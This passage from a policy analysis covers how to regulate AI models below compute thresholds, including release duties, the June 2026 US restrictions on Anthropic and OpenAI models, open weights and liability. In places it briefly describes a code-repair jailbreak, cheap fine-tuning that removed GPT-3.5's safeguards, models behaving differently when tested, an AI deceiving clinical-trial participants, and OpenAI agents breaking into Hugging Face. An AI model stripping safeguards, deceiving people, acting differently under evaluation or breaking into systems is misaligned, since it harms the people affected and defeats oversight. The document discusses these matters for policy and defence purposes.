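Official checks also had trouble detecting non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

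California's new law may have the same weakness, since it doesn't define "primarily relies" and leaves employers to judge first whether they do. But a dismissed worker has a stronger reason to complain than an applicant who never learns why she got no reply. The EU's registration rule partly helps, because regulators can see which providers claim an exemption, though not which ones ignore the Act. China's rules on AI companions probably worked faster because anyone could open Doubao and see whether it offered virtual partners, while the public can't check hiring software that way.

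### Criminals and undeclared uses

Someone who uses a small model to write malware will not file an impact assessment, register the purpose, appoint a human overseer or keep logs for an inspector. Criminal law already prohibits malware attacks, and a rule about AI use adds little deterrence for someone prepared to break that more serious law.

Defenders of use regulation can answer that most of the harms it addresses come from lawful businesses that regulators can find, such as a bank that scores borrowers unfairly. The ban on intimate imagery also shows that a law can target a tool's supplier when its users are hard to catch, since an app that undresses people in photographs needs to advertise and take payments. Targeting suppliers works less well as the tool becomes more general and easier to copy. For an attack with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, punishment comes after the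 damage, and the attacker may be abroad or dead. Use regulation therefore leaves the most serious risk from sub-threshold models largely to other measures.

AI agents pose a different problem because the same agent can do both low-risk and high-risk work. An agent that operates a computer can sort invoices and then rank job applicants, even if its provider describes it only as an office assistant. Under Article 25, a manager who asks it to rank applicants may turn her employer into the provider of a high-risk system. She is unlikely to know this, and a company with ten employees is unlikely to set up a quality-management system because of one request.

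The American laws avoid part of this problem because they apply based on the decision being made. If an employer asks a general agent whom to dismiss and primarily relies on its answer, SB 947 applies, whatever the vendor wrote in the manual. This works as long as a person or company makes a decision that the law names. Nobody chose to use OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a list of regulated uses would not have covered the break-in beforehand.

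The EU responded by regulating powerful models separately. Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. The comparison explains why legislators wanted rules for both uses and models. But most models below the compute threshold are subject only to the EU's basic duties for models, which do not require safety testing.

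### Models that the deployer cannot inspect

A hospital or employer usually buys access to an AI system without seeing the underlying model, but it can still test the system's outputs without knowing the model's parameters. For example, if a hiring tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 equally qualified women, women pass at 70% of the men's rate. American regulators treat anything below 80% as a rough sign of discrimination.

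Testing from outside works badly for rare failures. If a diagnostic system makes a dangerous error in one case out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The hospital would need about 30,000 trial cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A model with a hidden fault that appears only in particular circumstances could pass a much larger trial, and the supplier could change the model after the trial.

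The EU responds by requiring companies to pass information down the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions that describe its accuracy and known risks. Under the amended Article 25, the provider must also have a written agreement with its suppliers that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and a small developer that never tested its model for a medical use has no results to pass on.

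California's corroboration rule instead requires the manager to have evidence, apart from the software's score, that the employee did what the score implies. She doesn't have to explain how the software reached the score. The rule protects workers even when nobody involved understands the model, provided the manager has time to look for that evidence. A manager who gets 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

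## Duties on those who release, host or run models

Release duties apply to the developer that makes a model available, the website that offers it for download, and the cloud company that runs it for customers. Criminals will ignore rules about how they use a model, but they usually have to get it from one of these suppliers. Supporters think release is the right time to regulate because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, and because by then there is a finished model to test. If the tests work, the amount of compute used to train the model matters little.

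The approach does little about what happens inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so rules on release and customer access would hardly have helped.

### What each duty requires

Developers can either keep a model on machines that they or a cloud company control and let customers send requests over the internet, or publish its weights (parameters) for anyone to download. Each proposed duty works differently in the two cases.

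| Duty | Who carries it out | Model served online | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test before release | Developer | Developer can test again later and withdraw the model | Developer has one chance, before publication |
| Staged or vetted access | Developer | Developer can widen or narrow access at any time | Control ends at publication |
| Identity checks for dangerous functions | Developer or cloud company | Possible at sign-up or before unlocking a function | Possible only if the user rents someone else's machines |
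| Monitoring for misuse | Whoever runs the model | Provider can see every request | Nobody sees private use |
| Incident reports | Developer, host or cloud company | Provider can trace the account and its requests | Developer may learn of an attack from the news |
| Checks on hosted models | Hosting site or cloud company | Cloud company can add its own filters | Site can remove its copy but no others |

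The capability test would start with a short automated test of every model, for instance on finding security flaws or planning laboratory work with pathogens. Experts would spend weeks examining a model only if its score was worrying. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and 10 of them could seriously help an attacker. If the short test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the others, experts examine about 59 models instead of 1,000, and one dangerous model gets through. A stricter cutoff might catch that one too, but would cause more false alarms.

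The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, responded to a federal consultation with *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). MIRI asked for outside evaluators as well as the developer's own, and warned that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Vetted access is already in use. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos Preview model could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and released it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Access can also depend on the request. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that the later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came with filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

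Users would have to pass an identity check to use the functions that the filters block. A security company could prove its identity and get the full model, while everyone else used the restricted one. Large AI services already tie each request to an account, but Ansari notes that this is less thorough than the checks a bank makes on a new customer.

Monitoring requires providers to keep records long enough to find patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. These records reduce users' privacy, and Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. MIRI suggests having other AI systems do the monitoring so that fewer people read private conversations.

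California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents. New York has opened a registration portal for large frontier developers, and a new state office will oversee them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Release duties would also require reports from suppliers of smaller models and from cloud companies, which may notice an attack before the developer does.

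Hosting sites would have to check what they distribute. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim mentions his report that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures. A law could require such a site to identify uploaders, ask for test results and remove a dangerous tool when someone reports it.

Cloud companies can add their own checks to the developer's. Google screens for suspected child sexual abuse material in the images its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's own filters. Ansari also cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the United States require cloud companies to verify customers who rent computing power for advanced AI development. Verifying customers is easier when a few of them book thousands of chips for months than when people send enormous numbers of small, automated requests to finished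 models.

### Which measures providers could use now

Ansari's September 2026 paper *Beyond Training* lists 20 measures that apply while a model is running and sorts them by how close they are to practical use. Six produce evidence of what a system is doing (monitoring), seven show that the evidence is true (verification), and seven limit what the system can do (enforcement).

Ansari rated the measures by comparing academic research with product documentation that four providers had online in May 2026. He examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely and Amazon's cloud service more briefly. A measure counts as ready if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. When the evidence was unclear, he chose the less optimistic rating.

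| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 15 | Counting tokens per request, tying requests to accounts, licensing access by customer, filtering outputs, limiting request rates, restricting what agents may do, suspending access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Running the model on secure hardware that certifies which model it is |
| Five to ten years of research | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing its weights |
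| Speculative | 1 | Using the energy consumed by each request as a regulatory signal |

A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 measures, agreeing with the first rater on five and scoring the other two one step more pessimistically. The standard statistic for agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Neither figure is very reliable, because only seven measures were compared.

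"Ready" refers only to the technology, so Ansari separately judged how well each measure would work against opponents with different resources and roles. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 measures adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable one and 3 against a state. If a state runs the model on its own machines, none is adequate and 17 are useless or nearly so. The measures that are ready now would mostly stop casual misuse and make organised misuse harder.

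Some of these duties also depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation allowed an entry-level customer 50 requests a minute and a top-tier one 4,000, so someone with 80 entry-level accounts could match the top tier. A rate limit therefore works only if the provider checks identities well enough to detect that one person holds 80 accounts.

A law would also have to describe each measure precisely. All four providers filter outputs, but Anthropic does so on its own servers, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that customers have to call separately. If a law merely required providers to offer a filter, a customer who wanted unfiltered answers could leave it off. Providers can also withdraw commercial features. Ansari counts publishing test results among the ready measures, partly because of an evaluation service that OpenAI had scheduled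 to close on 30 November 2026.

The evidence comes from four of the world's largest providers. A small company that rents out an open-weight model may have few of these tools, but many of them, such as accounts, logs and rate limits, are ordinary parts of running an online service, so a law could reasonably require small providers to have them too.

### The federal orders of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to several leading models without using a compute threshold. It began on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with "covered frontier models" before their wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National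 Security Agency, which suggests that the reviews would depend on what a model can do. The order created no mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had to get an individual export licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Otherwise it would face civil and criminal penalties.

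Anthropic had released the models only days before. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The letter instead named two Anthropic products. Anthropic has not published their training compute, and the letter would have had the same effect if both had been below every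 compute threshold in American law.

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but gave no reason for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believes officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence to check its account against.

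The government exempted some trusted partners in a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic promised the government more access to models before release, according to GovConWire. The company also trained new filters, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested. Anthropic says the filters block the techniques in question 99.9% of the time but warns that they will also block more coding requests that are harmless, CyberScoop reports.

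Even a 99.9% filter needs monitoring behind it. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, but a provider that sees hundreds of them from one account can close it.

OpenAI received similar treatment later in June. The White House told it not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Sam Altman wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for a preview period. Hashim reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the decision because of cyber risks. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later and told the government he did not want the arrangement to last.

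No published standard governed either decision. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but that a statute should set out a clear and fair process for doing so. It argues that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments and private groups. Passing such tests gives a developer little certainty if officials can apply a different standard after release.

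Other critics, in a letter described in Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, said the order weakened American defenders without much hindering their adversaries, because widely available models had similar abilities. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over the loss of access. MeriTalk reports that the Congressional Research Service raised questions about the effect on competition and innovation. Nationality is also a crude test of danger, since the order barred a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

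Hashim agrees that the government acted without defined standards, but he considers this better than not acting. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). At the end of July, it was still unclear which models the voluntary scheme covered and whether it was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). By 13 October, the administration had not yet published the framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

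Companies have begun drafting part of a standard themselves. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

These actions show that a government can restrict a model by name, regardless of how much compute it took to train, but they are a poor guide to regulating the many models below the thresholds. Officials were dealing with two well-known companies that they could contact directly. A small developer can't tell from a secret benchmark or an unpublished letter whether its next model will be allowed.

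### Once the weights are public

Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the machines that ran Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights, users would have kept their copies, and a licence requirement for Anthropic would not have disabled them. MIRI called releasing weights irreversible for this reason.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this cheaply. Ansari relies on a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the weakness isn't unique to open models. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers upload and close their accounts, while the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know that anyone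 has retrained it.

Filters that run outside the model keep working when someone changes the model. If a customer rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, the company can still filter the answers, limit the number of requests and suspend the account. Lawmakers can therefore apply some duties to open models through the company that hosts them. This approach fails when the customer moves the model to a host with no filters or to a computer at home.

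The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies above certain financial thresholds to be able to stop a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill and notes that it exempts open-weight models, whose developers couldn't comply. The emergency shutdown power that California's agencies have proposed would have the same problem with downloaded copies.

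Developers can lose control of their models' weights. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and the next year someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to an unreleased model from the French company Mistral. Release duties therefore need to include securing the weights of models that a developer wants to keep closed.

### Testing before publication and duties on hosts

Since a developer can't take back weights once they are released, MIRI wants the model tested before release. Evaluators would strengthen the model in every available way and then try to get its help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. They would have to include fine-tuning, because users can remove the model's refusals and the test therefore can't rely on them. The developer could publish the weights if the evaluators were confident that they had drawn out the model's full abilities and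 still got no meaningful help.

A developer could also serve the model online for some months before publishing its weights. The developer would see how people tried to misuse the model and could cancel publication if the results were bad. Delay burdens the developer, but much less than a ban would.

Evaluators cannot test for everything people will later do with a published model. Someone may find a better way to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it on data the evaluators didn't have. MIRI conceded in 2024 that nobody could reliably rule out a dangerous ability, even after training. If a law required confidence that a model was safe, regulators would have to forbid the publication of any strong model. A workable law would have to allow some risk and specify which tests are enough.

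Hosting sites could enforce a testing requirement by refusing to list any model without a test report. This would be difficult because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them small modifications of others. If a short test cost $100, testing two million models would cost $200 million, mostly for harmless variations. A site could instead require tests only for original models and for modifications that reach, say, 10,000 downloads. A modification would then be downloaded 10,000 times before it had to be tested, but the test would still protect later users.

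Hosts can do more about careless or casual misuse than about a planned attack. Removing a tool for fake nude images from a popular website would keep it from many people who wouldn't know where else to look. A group prepared to build a weapon can download a model from a foreign site or a file-sharing network instead.

### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers' main objection is that these duties assume control they don't have. They can't monitor private users, report what they never see or shut down copies, so a law that required everyone to do these things would amount to a ban. Some also distrust the exemptions. According to thezvi, who opposes the developers on this question, one early complaint about the FRONTIER Act was that a regulator could later change its thresholds, although the July text only allows raising them.

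He replies that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes. That is true if some open models can cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a particular model below the thresholds can. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the 2024 consultation, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

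Restrictions would also hinder safety research. Outside researchers can study an open model's inner workings without a company's permission, and MIRI itself counts the loss of this research as a drawback. It wants new ways for researchers to study closed models, but these would depend on companies or governments granting access.

Events in June gave the open-source side another argument. At the G7 summit, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer if Washington could switch off their models overnight, National Law Review reports. A business that has downloaded a model doesn't face that risk, and many already prefer downloadable models. Alibaba's open Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and underlie about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If American law made it hard to publish weights, some users would switch to Chinese models, which American regulators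 can't test before release.

The burden on small developers depends on how a law treats modifications. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who favour duties on the original developer and voluntary guidance for people who modify its models, before any attempt to regulate those people directly. Under this approach, a student who fine-tunes a model to write poetry would have no legal duties, but neither would someone who trained a harmless model on data about pathogens and published the result, unless the law made an exception for dangerous subjects.

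## Making developers and deployers pay for harm

Rules on release must specify in advance which models need testing and who has to test them, whereas liability leaves those questions until a model has harmed someone. Tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully injured them, has no compute threshold, so someone harmed by a model trained with 10^22 FLOP can sue on the same grounds as someone harmed by one trained with 10^26. Developers who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. They can also choose their own precautions, and they usually know more than legislators about which ones work.

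The American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) makes the most ambitious case for this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A developer that releases a risky model earns the revenue, while other people bear much of the risk. Governments can tax carbon emissions because each ton does roughly the same damage, but nobody can measure how much danger a particular decision in an AI laboratory adds. Weil would therefore wait until harm occurs, when people can often trace it to a particular system, and make the responsible companies pay for it. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024), which expected tort law mainly to fill gaps until governments wrote proper safety rules. Governments have not yet written such rules for models below the American thresholds.

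### What a claimant must prove

| Form of liability | What the claimant must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable kind of harm | It took reasonable care |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | The product was reasonably safe |
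| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The defendant carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and that danger caused the harm | The activity was not abnormally dangerous; taking care is no defence |

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that some scholars consider a company negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, though others dispute this formula. A company that follows common industry practice may still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts ask what practice is reasonable, which can be stricter than what is common, and argues that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already carry some legal force.

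The claimant has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult, partly because courts don't treat deciding not to build a model as a reasonable precaution, according to a summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI claims but proposes making it easier to prove. Under this proposal, if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

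*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts developed product liability in the mid-twentieth century because customers had trouble proving a manufacturer's negligence. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. But complaints about AI usually concern the design that every copy shares, and many American courts then ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. Product liability also applies only to products, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a company's internal use of a model among the situations it fits badly.

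Under strict liability, people must pay for injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to apply the same rule to training and deploying unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems. The American doctrine covers only uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous when everyone is careful, so it may suit the largest training runs better than the fine-tuning of small models, which thousands of businesses do.

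Ramakrishnan objects that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $2 million, give other people $10 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cause $3 million in expected harm. Society would gain $9 million, but the developer would lose $1 million and so wouldn't release it. This objection matters most for open-weight models, whose developers give the parameters away. Weil replies that governments should subsidise useful research directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others. He adds that negligence law requires only established precautions, whereas a strictly liable developer saves money by inventing better ones.

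### Where claims fail

Suppose criminals use an open-weight model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, to write malware that shuts down a hospital. One company trained the model, another fine-tuned it on hacking exercises, and a third rented out the machines that ran it. A patient harmed because the hospital turned her away would face several problems in seeking compensation.

She may not be able to show that the first company could have foreseen such an attack. If the company's tests found that the model wrote good malware, the test report would help her. If the company never tested the model, she has less evidence, though she can argue that not testing was itself careless. This gives developers who fear lawsuits a reason not to investigate risks or tell anyone about them, which Ramakrishnan considers one of liability's worst effects.

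Causation is even harder to prove. The police may never learn which model the criminals used, and if they do, the developer can argue that the attack would have succeeded anyway. Suppose the model raised the attackers' chance of success from 40% to 60%. Of every 60 successful attacks, 40 would have succeeded without the model, and the other 20 succeeded because of it. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Each victim could show only a one-in-three chance that the model caused theirs, so every claim would fail and the developer would pay nothing, even for the attacks its model made possible.

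The criminals also chose to attack, and a later act can break the chain of causation between a developer's conduct and the harm (a *novus actus interveniens*). A developer might argue that a user who tricked its model into ignoring its safeguards committed such an act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the trick was sophisticated, so that a developer couldn't build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. American courts already hold some defendants, such as a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken, liable for other people's crimes that they should have expected. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap and well documented, so its developer can hardly claim that this step was unforeseeable. The patient must still show that publishing the model was careless.

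Each company in the chain can also blame the others. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts divide fault by reconstructing how a person and an AI system shared the planning of the action that caused harm. That requires records, which a cloud company may have but a home computer's owner will probably delete. The paper concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when such records are unavailable. Contracts are another obstacle for customers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that companies selling AI legal advice often limit their liability in their terms of service, although such terms would not usually bind a stranger like the patient.

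### When the developer can't pay

A claimant can win on every point and still recover little. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets and a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A precaution costing $200,000 would halve that chance.

The precaution lowers the expected harm from $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion) to $500,000, so society would save $500,000 by spending $200,000. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 million it has, so under strict liability its expected damages fall only from $50,000 to $25,000. A developer that cares only about money won't spend $200,000 to save $25,000.

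Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that a company ignores any liability beyond what it can pay. The table shows how the result changes with the developer's assets and the share of cases that victims win.

| Developer's assets | Saved by the precaution if victims always win | Saved if victims win 30% of the time |
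|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $25,000 | $7,500 |
| $400 million | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| $1 billion or more | $500,000 | $150,000 |

Even if victims always win, the precaution pays for itself only if the developer has more than $400 million. If victims win only 30% of the time, the precaution never pays for itself, however rich the developer is.

In this example, negligence works somewhat better than strict liability, provided that courts can tell which precautions were reasonable. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer who takes it avoids all liability and saves the full $50,000. The developer would then need $200 million in assets, instead of $400 million, for the precaution to be worthwhile.

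Small laboratories and start-ups train many of the models below the thresholds, and they are the developers most likely to lack the assets to pay damages. An established company that trains efficiently enough to stay below the thresholds has more to lose. Liability therefore gives the strongest incentives to companies that legislators could also regulate through rules for large developers, and much weaker incentives to the small companies those rules miss.

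### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. In the example, a policy covering the full $1 billion would cost about $1 million if the insurer charged only the expected loss, or $500,000 if the developer took the precaution. The developer would then spend $200,000 on the precaution to save $500,000 in premiums. Its lack of assets would no longer matter, because the insurer would pay the victims.

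This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and adjusts the premium. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium with or without the precaution, and doesn't save even the original $25,000 by taking it. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard". The policy must also be large enough. With a $100 million policy, the precaution would cut the premium by only $50,000, which is still too little to justify taking it.

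*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers reduce harm in practice. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research. Supporters of regulation by insurance cite insurers that audited policyholders, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Critics cite insurers that charged too little to win business, or rewarded policyholders for filling in forms. Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the insured company's customers. A company will lose some customers if its product hurts them, but they have less reason to leave if it hurts strangers.

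He therefore recommends a narrow insurance mandate for a few major developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialised insurer, perhaps a mutual that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with its own insurance company, known as a pure captive, because the risk would stay within the company and nobody outside would have a reason to check it.

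Trout's design leaves most small developers uninsured. To extend it to them, legislators would first have to decide who needs a policy, which is the same problem they have with compute thresholds. Weil would require cover that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This fits the risk better, but someone would have to test each model to set the amount. Weil would forbid deployment if a developer could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital from investors instead.

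Insurers also lack the experience of AI catastrophes they would need to calculate premiums. If the insurer in the example estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, the precaution would cut the premium by only $50,000, so the developer would skip it. If it estimated 1 in 100, the premium would be $10 million, a fifth of everything the developer owns. Trout replies that insurers have faced similar problems with nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics. Open-weight models create another problem because copies stay in use for years after the developer has stopped earning money or paying premiums.

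*Law Proofing the Future* favours insurance that potential victims buy for themselves, as drivers and patients already do. Our hypothetical hospital could insure against cyberattacks without knowing who trained the model. The policy would compensate the hospital, but the developer would still have no reason to take the precaution unless the insurer could recover the payout from it.

### Weil's punitive damages

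Some catastrophes are too large for any insurer to cover, and a court can't collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the courts. Weil would make developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation for the claimant's actual losses.

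In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. A developer that expects to pay such damages has a reason to look for deception before it deploys the system.

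Current American law makes an award like this very unlikely. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and according to the summary of Weil's research, there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In his example, the defendant owes $200 in punitive damages for every dollar of actual loss, but the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy the Constitution. Weil thinks state courts could change the common-law requirements, but that legislation is more likely to do so.

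The size of the award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil answers that regulators have to make such estimates too, and must do so before a failure has revealed something about the system's faults.

Weil's approach also requires a smaller harm to occur first and lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten such deployments leads to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award covers a tenth of the risk, and the court would have to award $20 billion to cover all of it. Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if developers expect few of these smaller harms. In replies to comments on his summary, he also accepts that a company might work to eliminate small, embarrassing failures while doing little to prevent the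 catastrophe itself. He would make the formula depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

A developer with $50 million can't pay a $2 billion award, so punitive damages do little about small developers unless an insurer covers the award. California and some other states bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so Weil's two proposals could work together there only if the law changed. He still supported combining them in February 2026, when he presented the idea in a talk announced as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

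### The EU's new product rules

European legislators have made it easier to sue over software without adopting anything like punitive damages. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires member states to change their national laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. They replace a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of a product includes software, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and it covers AI systems regardless of compute.

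The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
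- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

A company doesn't owe less when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. This would help the patient in the hospital example, though she would first have to show that a model which helps criminals write malware is defective. The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably use that defence for hidden faults, but member states can exclude it.

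Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that loses $1 billion in a cyberattack can't use it to recover any of that money. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the claimant uses it solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant doesn't use for work at all.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, which protects a student who publishes a small model as a hobby. A company that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, but courts have not yet settled which releases count as commercial. If a manufacturer builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects. But if a criminal downloads the model and uses it to cause harm,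 the victim may have nobody to sue.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which can cover harms that product law leaves out, such as discrimination. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to 27 national laws.

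### American legislation and the chatbot cases

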